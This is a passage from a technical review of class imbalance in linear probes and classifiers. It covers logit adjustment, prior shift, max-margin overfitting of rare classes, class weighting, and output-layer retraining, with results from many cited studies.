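Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, take it out by subtraction. Their aim is to minimize balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, because the majority-class baseline can get a low ordinary error. A classifier divides the space of possible features into regions $R_k$, one for each predicted class. The two kinds of accuracy are then

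$$\text{overall} = \sum_k \pi_k \int_{R_k} p(z \mid k)\,dz, \qquad \text{balanced} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \int_{R_k} p(z \mid k)\,dz .$$

To maximize overall accuracy, one should assign each $z$ to the class with the largest $\pi_k\, p(z \mid k)$. For balanced accuracy, it should go to the class with the largest $p(z \mid k)$. Since the logits estimate $\log p(z \mid k) + \log \pi_k$, subtracting the log prevalence leaves the quantity that matters for balanced accuracy:

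$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \big[\, s_k(z) - \tau \log \pi_k \,\big].$$

The derivation gives $\tau = 1$. In the example, this adds 4.60 to $2t - 4.60$ and moves the threshold from 2.30 to 0. The adjustment requires only the class frequencies in the training data, with no retraining. Menon and colleagues note that the idea is old and cite King and Zeng among its earlier users.

Subtracting the log frequencies after training lowered balanced error for networks trained on four long-tailed image datasets: from 27.2% to 22.6% on a version of CIFAR-10, from 61.6% to 58.2% on CIFAR-100, from 53.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet, and from 38.7% to 34.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. The features and weights stayed the same, so three to five points of the original error came from the constant terms. The remaining error is much larger, and this test can't show how much of it is due to the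 features.

Another way to apply this idea is to add $\tau \log \pi_k$ to each logit during training and omit it at prediction. For deep networks the two versions can give different results, because training may produce different features. For a linear probe with no penalty on its intercepts, they are equivalent, since the intercepts can absorb any constant. Using both would correct for prevalence twice, which Menon and colleagues expect to be harmful.

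An alternative is to rescale each class's weights, on the theory that common classes end up with larger weights. Menon and colleagues show that this can fail even in simple cases. If a rare class has a negative logit and some other class has a positive one, multiplying each by a positive number can never put the rare class first, but adding a constant to the rare class's logit can. In a simulation with two normally distributed classes, one with a prevalence of 5%, logit adjustment with a suitable $\tau$ matched the lowest possible balanced error, while rescaling the weights only made the results worse.

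### What the adjustment assumes

Logit adjustment relies on the logits being accurate estimates of log probability. If a network is overconfident, its logits are too far apart, and subtracting $\log \pi_k$ may be too small a correction. Multiplying $\log \pi_k$ by a larger $\tau$ can make up for this. On CIFAR-10, the best value of $\tau$ reduced balanced error to 19.1%, from 22.6% at $\tau = 1$.

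In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) measured one such inaccuracy by comparing the average probability that trained networks assigned to each class over the training images with the class's actual share of those images. For the rarest group of classes, the average was 13% too low on a long-tailed ImageNet and 72% too low on the most unequal version of CIFAR-100. They also varied the coefficient in the training version of the adjustment. On a long-tailed version of Places365, raising it from 1.1 to 1.6 increased recall for the rarest classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and lowered it for the most common ones from 35.5% to 31.2%. Average recall was highest at 1.3, but the differences were small, and they seem to have chosen this value based on test recall.

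A fully trained linear probe can't have this particular fault on its own training set. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each unpenalized intercept is zero, which means that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n p_k(x_i) = \frac{n_k}{n},$$

where $n_k$ is now the number of training examples in class $k$. The average predicted probability for each class thus equals the class's share of the training data exactly. This is no guarantee for new examples, since a probe can also overfit a small class. It is therefore still sensible to choose $\tau$ on validation data.

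The correction must also be the same for every input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, illustrate how this can go wrong with a classifier that has seen many more cats than leopards. It gives a picture of a distant, partly hidden leopard a 70% probability of being a cat, and a picture of a real cat 67%. Correcting the leopard's label requires raising the leopard logit by more than $\ln(70/30) = 0.85$, but any increase above $\ln(67/33) = 0.71$ makes the classifier call the real cat a leopard. Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed offsets can put two classes in the right order everywhere when different inputs need contradictory corrections like these. Their own method, whose correction depends on the input, improved little on fixed offsets for image datasets, but considerably more for several text datasets and for diagnosing rare diseases. So for images, at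 least, a fixed offset for each class seems to achieve most of what this kind of correction can.

Finally, the features of each class must have the same distribution in the training data as in the data where the classifier will be used, so that $p(z \mid k)$ stays fixed while $\pi_k$ changes. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, found that fine-tuning all of CLIP on long-tailed data broke this assumption for rare classes, whose features were then distributed differently in the training and test images. With the logit-adjusted loss in both cases, full fine-tuning scored 72.9% on the long-tailed ImageNet and 46.4% on the long-tailed Places, while training only a classifier scored 73.5% and 48.5%. Frozen features are safer in this respect because the model doesn't adapt to the probe's training examples, but freezing doesn't help if the new data come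 from, say, a different microscope.

### When the class shares change

The same identity explains why a probe's accuracy can change from one dataset to another even if its recall for each class stays the same. In the two-class example, the probe with a threshold of 2.30 has a recall of 9.7% for the rare class and 99.95% for the common class. Its overall accuracy is 99.05% when the rare class makes up 1% of the data, 90.9% when it makes up 10%, and 54.8% when it makes up 50%. With a threshold of 0, both recalls are 84.1%, so accuracy is 84.1% in all three cases.

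Prior shift, or label shift, is a change in class shares with no change in what each class looks like. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when the same symptoms should lead to a diagnosis more readily. Adding $\log(\pi_k^{\text{new}}/\pi_k^{\text{old}})$ to each logit adapts a classifier to the new shares. Logit adjustment with $\tau = 1$ is the special case in which all the new shares are equal. If the rare class's share in the earlier example rose from 1% to 10%, the best threshold would fall from 2.30 to 1.10, and switching to it would raise accuracy from 90.9% to 93.0%.

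In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured how class balance affects accuracy on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then compared its accuracy on a balanced test set and on test sets where the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Accuracy differed by as much as 0.18, while balanced accuracy and AUROC remained stable. When they recalibrated the networks for the new class shares, the largest difference grew to 0.41, probably because the networks then predicted common classes more often and so did badly on the balanced set. But recalibration improved decisions on the new data, with about a quarter fewer errors on average in the two-class tasks.

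Godau and colleagues recommend estimating performance in a new setting by weighting each class's error rate by how common that class is expected to be there. This needs only an estimate of the new class shares, not new labelled images. Only one of the 53 earlier papers they reviewed that used the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

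## Why does a probe overfit rare classes more than common ones?

A probe often has about as many features as labelled examples, so it can fit chance patterns in its training set as well as real differences between classes. Fitting the noise in 50 rare examples takes far fewer features than fitting the noise in 5,000 common ones. The probe that best fits the training set therefore relies more on chance patterns for the rare class, and these patterns don't carry over to new examples. This adds to the threshold effect of low prevalence, which occurs even with unlimited data.

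### When a probe can fit its training set perfectly

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, calculated the size of this effect in a simple model. An example belongs to the rare class ($y = +1$) with probability $\pi$ and to the common class ($y = -1$) otherwise. Its $d$ features are

$$z = y\mu + g, \qquad g \sim N(0, I_d),$$

so the classes are two round clouds of the same size, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The length $\|\mu\|$ is half the distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise $g$. The ideal direction for a probe's weights is $\mu$ itself, but the probe has to estimate it from $n$ examples. Classical statistics assumes that $n$ is much larger than $d$, which makes the estimate nearly exact. Lyu and colleagues instead let $n$ and $d$ grow together, with a fixed ratio $n/d$.

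There is then a critical value of $n/d$, which depends on $\pi$ and $\|\mu\|$. Some flat boundary almost certainly separates the training set without error below this value, and almost certainly none does above it. The training set can be separable even when the features contain no information about the class. As $\|\mu\|$ shrinks to zero, which removes that information, the formula gives a critical value of 2 examples per dimension if the classes are equally common, but about 11 if the rare class has a prevalence of 2%. A rare class is easier to separate because there are fewer examples to put on its side of the boundary. With 2,000 normally distributed features, a probe could perfectly fit 20,000 examples even if someone had picked 400 of them at random and labelled them "rare".

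### Training logits and test logits

On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights of a separating probe always lowers the loss. The direction of the weights still converges, and gradient descent approaches the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training examples. A probe with an L2 penalty approaches the same boundary as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore study the max-margin classifier, with its weight vector $\beta$ scaled to length 1. Its logit is $\beta \cdot z + \beta_0$, where $\beta_0$ is the intercept, and it predicts the rare class when the logit is positive.

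For a new example, $\beta \cdot z$ is the sum of $y\,\beta\cdot\mu$ and $\beta\cdot g$. The first part equals $y\rho\|\mu\|$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between $\beta$ and $\mu$. It is 1 if the probe has found the ideal direction and 0 if its direction is useless. The second part is a standard normal variable, because $\beta$ has length 1 and is independent of the new example's noise. Test logits are therefore normal, with mean $\rho\|\mu\| + \beta_0$ in the rare class and $-\rho\|\mu\| + \beta_0$ in the common class. An error is a logit on the wrong side of zero, so the error rates approach

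$$\text{rare: } \Phi(-\rho\|\mu\| - \beta_0), \qquad \text{common: } \Phi(-\rho\|\mu\| + \beta_0),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The fitted $\beta_0$ is negative, which raises the first error and lowers the second.

For illustration, suppose $\rho\|\mu\| = 1.4$ and $\beta_0 = -0.9$. The probe then misclassifies $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%, of the rare class and $\Phi(-2.3)$, or 1%, of the common class. With the same weights and $\beta_0 = 0$, it misclassifies 8% of each.

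Training logits behave differently because the noise in the training examples influenced the choice of $\beta$. Multiplying each logit by $y$ makes it positive when the prediction is right. For a typical training example, the result is then distributed like

$$\max\{\kappa,\; \rho\|\mu\| + G + y\beta_0\},$$

where $G$ is standard normal and $\kappa$ is the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. This is the same bell curve as for test logits, except that every value below $\kappa$ has moved up to exactly $\kappa$. Some of those values would have been negative, and they correspond to the errors that the probe will make on new data.

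The probe can't push its training logits up without limit, because the average squared push over the training set is $(1-\rho^2)\,d/n$. If the rare class makes up a fraction $\pi = 0.15$ of the training set, pushing every rare example up by one unit adds 0.15 to this average, while doing the same for every common example adds 0.85. The efficient solution is therefore to place the boundary closer to the rare class, so that most common examples need no push, and to push the few rare examples a long way. In the max-margin solution, the total push is the same for both classes, so the average push per example is $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as large in the rare class, or 5.7 times here.

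Lyu and colleagues simulated this case with $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 4{,}000$, $\pi = 0.15$ and $\|\mu\| = 1.75$. The logits had the predicted shapes, and more than half of the rare training examples were at the margin. For these settings, the theory gives $\rho \approx 0.72$, $\beta_0 \approx -0.60$ and $\kappa \approx 0.94$, with about 61% of rare and 18% of common training examples at the margin. The table shows the corresponding errors and those of a classifier that is given $\mu$.

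| | Rare-class error | Common-class error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted probe, training examples | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted probe, new examples | 25% | 3% |
| $\mu$ known, threshold set for overall accuracy | 10% | 1% |
| Fitted probe with $\beta_0 = 0$, new examples | 10% | 10% |
| $\mu$ known, $\beta_0 = 0$ | 4% | 4% |

Low prevalence alone would cause an error of 10% on the rare class. Learning from limited data adds another 15 percentage points to that error, but only 2 to the error on the common class.

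Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in three real datasets. For images, they used 512 features from a frozen ResNet-18 to tell dogs from deer in 555 examples, a tenth of them deer. For text, they used 768 features from the language model BERT to classify 6,377 film reviews, 2% of them negative. For single cells, they used the measured activity of 2,000 genes, without any pretrained model, to tell apart two kinds of T cell in 953 cells, 20% of them the rarer kind. In each case, normal curves cut off at the margin fitted the training logits well, and test accuracy was lower for the rare class. The reviews were separable despite having more than eight examples per dimension, because only about 128 were negative. The study tested only a few selected pairs of classes, and the ResNet-18 had already trained on other images with the same labels, so the results are better evidence for the shape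 of the distortion than for its usual size.

The distortion is milder when the training set is too large for the probe to separate. Low training logits then shift towards higher values instead of collecting at a single value, and this effect disappears as $n/d$ grows.

### Moving the boundary back

Margin rebalancing requires rare training examples to be at least $\tau$ times as far from the boundary as common ones, where $\tau$ is a number that the researcher chooses. This sounds like a different way to train, but Lyu and colleagues prove that on separable data it leaves $\beta$ unchanged and only moves the intercept:

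$$\beta_0(\tau) = \beta_0(1) + \frac{\tau - 1}{\tau + 1}\,\kappa(1).$$

Here $\beta_0(1)$ and $\kappa(1)$ are the intercept and margin of the ordinary max-margin classifier. One can therefore make the correction after training. In the simulated example, $\tau \approx 4.4$ brings the intercept to zero and gives the 10% errors in the fourth row of the table. The training set can't determine the best intercept, because any shift smaller than $\kappa$ still classifies every training example correctly. Choosing it requires held-out examples or a theory like this one, in which the best $\tau$ grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ for small $\pi$.

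Rebalancing can't correct a bad direction. Even with the best $\tau$, both errors equal $\Phi(-\rho\|\mu\|)$, and they increase if the rare class becomes rarer, the centres move closer together or the number of examples per dimension falls.

For very rare classes, Lyu and colleagues study a limit in which $d$ grows while the prevalence $\pi$ falls. The outcome depends on how $\|\mu\|$ compares with $d/n_+$, where $n_+ = \pi n$ is the number of rare training examples.

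| Strength of the signal | Ordinary max-margin classifier | With a suitable $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| High: $d/n_+ \ll \|\mu\|^2$ | Both errors go to 0 | Not needed |
| Moderate: $\|\mu\|^2 \ll d/n_+ \ll \|\mu\|^4$ | Rare error goes to 100%, common error to 0 | Both errors go to 0 |
| Low: $d/n_+ \gg \|\mu\|^4$ | No better than chance | No better than chance |

In the middle case, the probe has learned a very good direction but misses almost every rare example. In one set of simulations with 2,000 features and about 4,300 training examples, the theoretical boundaries between the cases are at about 200 and 20 rare examples, although the changes are gradual at any finite size.

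A rough calculation explains the last row. The average of the rare examples is $\mu$ plus noise with squared length about $d/n_+$. If the noise is much longer than $\mu$, the cosine between this average and $\mu$ is about $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d/n_+}$. Substituting that for $\rho$ makes $\rho\|\mu\|$ about $\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt{d/n_+}$, which is large only if $\|\mu\|^4$ is much larger than $d/n_+$. Adding examples of the common class would do little to improve the rare-class average.

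### Extreme imbalance leaves only the average

An older result shows that this average can be all that logistic regression uses from the rare class. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, kept the rare examples and the number of features fixed while the number of common examples, $N$, went to infinity. The intercept falls without limit, roughly as $-\log N$, but the weights usually approach a useful finite value. A rare example with features $z_i$ contributes

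$$\beta_0 + \beta\cdot z_i - \log\!\big(1 + e^{\beta_0 + \beta\cdot z_i}\big)$$

to the log-likelihood. As $\beta_0$ goes to $-\infty$, the last term vanishes. The sum over the rare examples then depends on them only through their number and their average $\bar z$. If the common class is normally distributed with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the weights approach $\Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar z - \mu_0)$, regardless of how the rare examples are spread around $\bar z$.

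Owen tried this on 29,812 chemical compounds with six measured properties, of which 608 compounds were active. Replacing all 608 with a single compound at their average changed the intercept from −3.7 to −10.1. The two largest weights went from 4.63 to 4.62 and from 4.81 to 4.98, small changes compared with their standard errors of 0.70 and 0.85.

This can be a serious limitation if a rare class has subtypes. If two subtypes lie on opposite sides of a normally distributed common class, their average may be at the common class's centre. The weights then approach zero, even if a flat boundary could separate one of the subtypes from the common class quite well.

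Owen's result requires the common class to surround $\bar z$ in every direction and not to have very heavy tails. In one counterexample, the common class fills the interval from 0 to 1 and the two rare points are at 0.5 and 2. Their average is 1.25, which is outside that interval, so the weight keeps growing with $N$. A probe with thousands of features and only a few thousand examples may also be far from Owen's limit, and if its training set is separable, the max-margin analysis applies instead. But the number of rare examples matters a lot in both settings. Wang proved in 2020 that this number limits the precision of logistic regression even when the total number of examples is huge, according to *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026).

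### Why class weights can stop working

A common remedy for imbalance is to multiply the loss on each rare example by a weight $\omega$, often the ratio of common to rare examples. With unlimited data this favours balanced accuracy, but on separable data its effect fades during training. Suppose a training example is at distance $m$ from the boundary and the weight vector has length $R$. When $Rm$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-Rm}$, and

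$$\omega e^{-Rm} = e^{-R\,(m - \ln\omega / R)} .$$

The class weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln\omega/R$. For $\omega = 100$, that distance is 0.46 if $R = 10$ and 0.005 if $R = 1{,}000$. On separable data without a penalty, $R$ grows without bound, so in the limit the class weights don't affect the boundary. They affect only how fast training reaches it, as *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains.

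Byrd and Lipton observed this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) for logistic regression on separable points in a plane, where probes with different class weights all approached the max-margin line. They then trained whole networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes through the data, the class weights had no clear effect on how many test images the networks classified as dogs. Networks with different class weights agreed with each other about as much as networks that differed only in their random seed.

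The formula also shows why an L2 penalty or early stopping can restore the effect of class weights, since either keeps $R$ from growing too large. The same class weight can therefore have different effects at different values of $\lambda$, so it makes sense to tune the two together. The evidence on networks is mixed. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that an L2 penalty restored the effect in a two-class image test, but not in a test with unequal classes.

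In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on 100 images of each of two handwritten digits and 10 of each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With class weights, accuracy on all four digits had improved at a similar rate by step 70. This network was also learning its features, so the timings don't carry over to probes.

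Weights also work when there are too many examples to separate, but the usual ratio may be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed a linear classifier with a squared loss on the same two-cloud model. With $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$, the weight that equalizes the two errors is

$$\omega = r + (r - 1)\,\frac{d/n}{2\pi - d/n} .$$

If $\pi = 0.2$ and there are five examples per dimension, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. The formula applies only if $d/n < 2\pi$, which means there must be more than half as many rare examples as features. With 2,048 features and fewer than 1,024 rare examples, no finite weight equalizes the errors. The exact values would differ for logistic regression, but when Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image network with cross-entropy, the best weight was again larger when there were fewer examples.

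Discarding examples of the common class until the classes are equal in size changes the boundary, even on separable data, but it wastes information. For $\pi = 0.2$, five examples per dimension and $\|\mu\| = 2$, the formulas in *Thumb on the Scale* give an error of 9.1% in both classes after discarding, compared with 5.5% for the best weight. A classifier that used the true $\mu$ would have an error of 2.3%.

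### Rare classes in language-model probes

Using fewer features might reduce overfitting if the problem is having too many features for the number of rare examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested one version of this idea on the internal features of Gemma-2-9B, a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's features as a much longer list, with only a few entries active for any one input. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 entries whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

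One study compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline came from a front page. It varied the share of positive examples in 19 steps from 5% to 95%, with the same share in the test set. For each task, it selected the method with the best validation AUROC, first from five standard methods, including logistic regression on the original features with a tuned L2 penalty, and then from those five plus the sparse probes. Adding the sparse probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any class ratio, although validation tended to select them more often at the extreme ratios. The result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B.

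One possible explanation is that the tuned penalty already prevents much of the overfitting that a shorter list of features would prevent. Another is that choosing the list also depends on the few rare examples. The experiments don't measure errors in the intercept, because AUROC doesn't depend on the intercept. They also use a prevalence of 5%, which is not especially low.

If class weighting mostly moves the intercept, it should also do little to improve AUROC. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this for linear probes that detect harmful text, where balancing the classes in training changed AUROC by between +0.4 and −2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

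Extra common examples can improve a probe even when there are very few rare ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam from 1 to 10 spam emails, with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. The larger set raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best types of probe. In a similar test on dishonest answers, using 340 honest ones raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. Owen's formula suggests that extra common examples help when positives are few because the weights depend on the mean and covariance of the common class, which can't be estimated well from a handful of ordinary emails.

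## When a rare class scores badly, is the representation or the probe at fault?

Fitting a different linear classifier to the same features can often show whether the representation or the probe is at fault. If the new classifier finds many more of the rare examples in held-out data without producing many false positives, the features already contained usable information that the first classifier missed. If it doesn't, either could still be at fault, because the new classifier may have had too few rare examples to learn from.

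The test works for both a probe and a model's own output layer, since both are linear classifiers on a layer's features. Most of the evidence concerns output layers, because researchers who train whole networks on imbalanced classes want to know which part of the network to fix.

### Retraining only the output layer

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known version of this test in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They used ImageNet-LT, a reduced ImageNet whose 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images each. They first trained a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with every image equally likely to be sampled. They then froze the features, gave the output layer new random weights and trained it for 10 more passes through the data with class-balanced sampling, which picks a class at random and then an image from that class. The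 test set has the same number of images for every class, so overall accuracy is also balanced accuracy.

| Recall on ImageNet-LT (%) | Many images (over 100) | Medium (20–100) | Few (under 20) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network, class-balanced sampling | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary features, retrained output layer | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
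| Ordinary features, τ-normalized weights | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary features, nearest class mean | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |

Retraining the output layer on the same features raised recall for the rarest classes from 7.7% to 27.0%. Guessing rare classes more often can't explain this, because the group has over a hundred classes, and assigning every image to one of them at random would give a recall below 1%. Overall accuracy also rose by five points, so the gains outweighed the losses on common classes.

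Class-balanced sampling helped much less when Kang and colleagues used it to train the whole network from the start. Overall accuracy was 49.5% when only the output layer changed during the second stage, and 46.3% or 48.8%, depending on the learning rate, when the features could change too.

Kang and colleagues conclude that data imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning good representations, which goes further than their experiment supports. They compared ways of sampling the same unequal data but never added images of the rare classes, so they can't show whether or how much scarcity harmed the features. After retraining, recall was still 34 points lower for the rarest classes than for the most common ones, and either scarce labels or worse features could explain the gap.

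The gap between common and rare classes can also be much smaller. On iNaturalist, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a recall of 75.7% for common species and 61.7% for rare ones. Rescaling the output layer's weights changed these figures to 71.1% and 69.3%. Equal recall is weak evidence of equally good features, because moving the boundaries far enough can often produce it. Overall accuracy also rose from 65.8% to 69.3%, which is better evidence that the original boundaries were in the wrong place.

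### Class size and the length of the weights

The rescaling came from something Kang and colleagues noticed in the trained output layers: classes with more training images had longer weight vectors. Leaving out the intercept, the logit for class $k$ is

$$w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the weights and the features. If two classes are at the same angle and the cosine is positive, the one with the longer vector wins. τ-normalization shortens the long vectors:

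$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert^{\tau}} .$$

With $\tau = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\tau = 1$ all the weight vectors have the same length. The best value on ImageNet-LT validation data was 0.7. The rescaling required no retraining and left the direction of every weight vector unchanged.

Kang and colleagues found that the intercepts hardly mattered and dropped them, although in theory prevalence should mostly affect the intercepts. This is probably because the features of these networks are never negative, so their average $m$ is far from zero. Each logit then contains the constant $w_k \cdot m$, which training can adjust through the weights instead of an intercept.

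The nearest-class-mean classifier has no trained weights. It averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. Having more training images helps a class only by making its average more precise. This classifier did slightly better on the rarest classes than the retrained output layer, so images of those classes must often have been closest to their own class's average.

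However, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* that the length of a weight vector is an unreliable sign of bias. Adding the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class adds $v \cdot z$ to every logit, which changes the lengths but not the predicted probabilities. An L2 penalty removes this freedom by making the weight vectors sum to zero. Without one, two output layers that always predict the same probabilities could have quite different patterns of lengths, and τ-normalization would rescale them differently.

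Lu and colleagues also compared ways of fitting the output layer on a single set of frozen features, from a network trained on a long-tailed CIFAR-100. Recall for the rarest classes was 14.3% with the ordinary loss, 31.0% with logit adjustment after training, 34.3% with τ-normalization and 37.5% with a loss that gives rare classes more weight. The last of these also had the highest overall accuracy, at 54.3% compared with 48.4% for the ordinary loss. A low score for a rare class from one default fit is therefore little evidence against the features. (The published results for re-sampling match those of the ordinary loss to the last digit in every column, which is probably a mistake.)

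Very small corrections can work as well as a complete refit. In one experiment in *Distribution Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) kept a trained ResNet-50 and its output layer fixed and learned only one constant for each of the thousand classes to add to the logits, using a loss that favoured rare classes. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose from 41.6% to 49.6%. Kang and colleagues had reached 47.3% with the same architecture by retraining the whole output layer, which has about two million weights. This fits the theory of rare-class overfitting, since a few rare images may be enough to set a constant but not to learn a good direction.

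### Does retraining still help after a corrected loss?

In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) started with networks trained using Balanced Softmax, a loss that accounts for class prevalence by applying logit adjustment with $\tau = 1$ during training. They then froze the features and retrained only the output layer on batches in which every class was equally likely to appear. They compared each network before and after this retraining.

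Recall for the rarest classes rose by 4.5 to 14.0 points across all eight settings tested, but results on the two larger datasets also show a downside.

| Recall (%) | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, before | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-LT, after | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT, before | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Places-LT, after | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

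The overall figures are almost exactly the plain averages of the three groups' figures, so each group seems to contain about a third of the classes. If so, the "few" group here is much broader than the one in Kang and colleagues' results, and the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

On ImageNet-LT, the retrained layer found more of the rare classes but was worse overall. The training recipe suggests why. Terven and colleagues kept the log-prevalence term in the loss even though the batches were now balanced. With balanced batches, the ideal solution satisfies

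$$s_k(z) + \log \pi_k = \log p(z \mid k) + \text{constant},$$

so the logits used for prediction are $s_k(z) = \log p(z \mid k) - \log \pi_k$, up to a constant. For the best balanced accuracy they should be $\log p(z \mid k)$ alone. The recipe therefore corrects for prevalence twice, like logit adjustment with $\tau = 2$, and so favours rare classes too much. The real output layer may not go that far, because its weight vectors have a fixed length and it trains only briefly. But common classes losing nine points on ImageNet-LT, and ending up below rare ones on Places-LT, is what one would expect from overcorrection.

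Terven and colleagues did not test the choice of loss in the second stage, which they list as a limitation. Their results still show that the same features can support much higher recall for rare classes. The results are weaker evidence that the first output layer was badly fitted, since overall accuracy rose by less than a point in five of the eight settings and fell in one.

### Better balance or more labels?

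Refitting the classifier can change the class balance, the number of labels and the examples all at once. If the score then improves, the features were usable, but the improvement doesn't show what was wrong with the original classifier.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, separated some of these changes. They studied rare groups within classes, such as waterbirds photographed on land, which networks often misclassify because most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer on held-out examples helped such groups, even when those examples seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues found that the benefit came mainly from better group balance during retraining, and that retraining brought no improvement when the balance matched the original training.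 Their experiments didn't support their suspicion that fresh examples helped because the network had squeezed the features of its training images too close together.

The number of labels can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues also took features learned from ImageNet-LT and retrained the output layer on the full, balanced ImageNet. This worked far better than existing methods for rebalancing ImageNet-LT, and they attribute the gap to a biased decision boundary. But the full dataset has about 1,280 images per class on average, while the rebalancing methods had as few as five for some classes. Part of the gap must come from this shortage of labels, which rebalancing cannot fix. The experiment does show that a network can learn useful features for a class from very few images of it.

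A similar question arises for networks that learn several tasks in sequence and retrain on stored examples of the old ones. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports that a small store was enough to keep the old classes linearly separable, as measured by a probe. The output layer needed a much larger store, and matched the probe only when the store contained nearly all the old data.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) describes a case where classes vanish from a model's predictions even though they aren't rare in the data as a whole. In federated learning, several participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages the copies. Here, ten participants had very different mixes of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The averaged model correctly classified 43.1% of test images, but none of the cats or deer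 and only 0.5% of the aeroplanes.

A linear probe on the same model's features, trained on the full training set, scored 64.7%. On a model whose participants had similar data, the probe scored 68.5%. The study doesn't report the probe's recall for each class. But if the probe that scored 64.7% had still missed every cat, deer and aeroplane, it would have needed to average 92% on the other seven classes, so it almost certainly identified some images from those three classes correctly.

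Fine-tuning the output layer on 200 images, 20 per class, raised accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%. This was still 15 points below the 68.3% reached by the model trained on similar data, and the study takes the gap as a sign that the features had also deteriorated. But a linear classifier trained for longer on the same features, with all the labels, came within four points of the comparison probe, which suggests that most of the 15-point gap had another cause.

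The study also isolated a small subnetwork for each class that classified nearly all of that class's images correctly, even for cats and deer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score covers only images of that class, so a subnetwork that labeled every image "cat" would score 100% on the cat class.

### Rare cells in three biology models

The same question matters in single-cell biology, where rare cell types are often the ones involved in disease. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) trained three pretrained models, scGPT, scBERT and Geneformer, to label cells from their gene activity. They used three datasets, six losses and three random seeds, for a total of 162 runs. They trained scGPT and Geneformer in full but kept most of scBERT frozen.

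With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, accuracy was higher than macro-F1 in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and macro-F1 was higher than average recall on rare cell types (those with less than 5% of the training cells). The highest accuracy was 97.5%, on the pancreas dataset, where average recall on rare types was only 0.71.

The losses differed most on a dataset from people with multiple sclerosis, which has 18 cell types. These are averages over the three models:

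| Loss | Treatment of rare classes | Macro-F1 | Rare-class recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 0.656 | 0.596 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | Weight inversely proportional to class size | 0.721 | 0.687 |
| Class-balanced | Similar, but the weights level off for very large classes | 0.716 | 0.685 |
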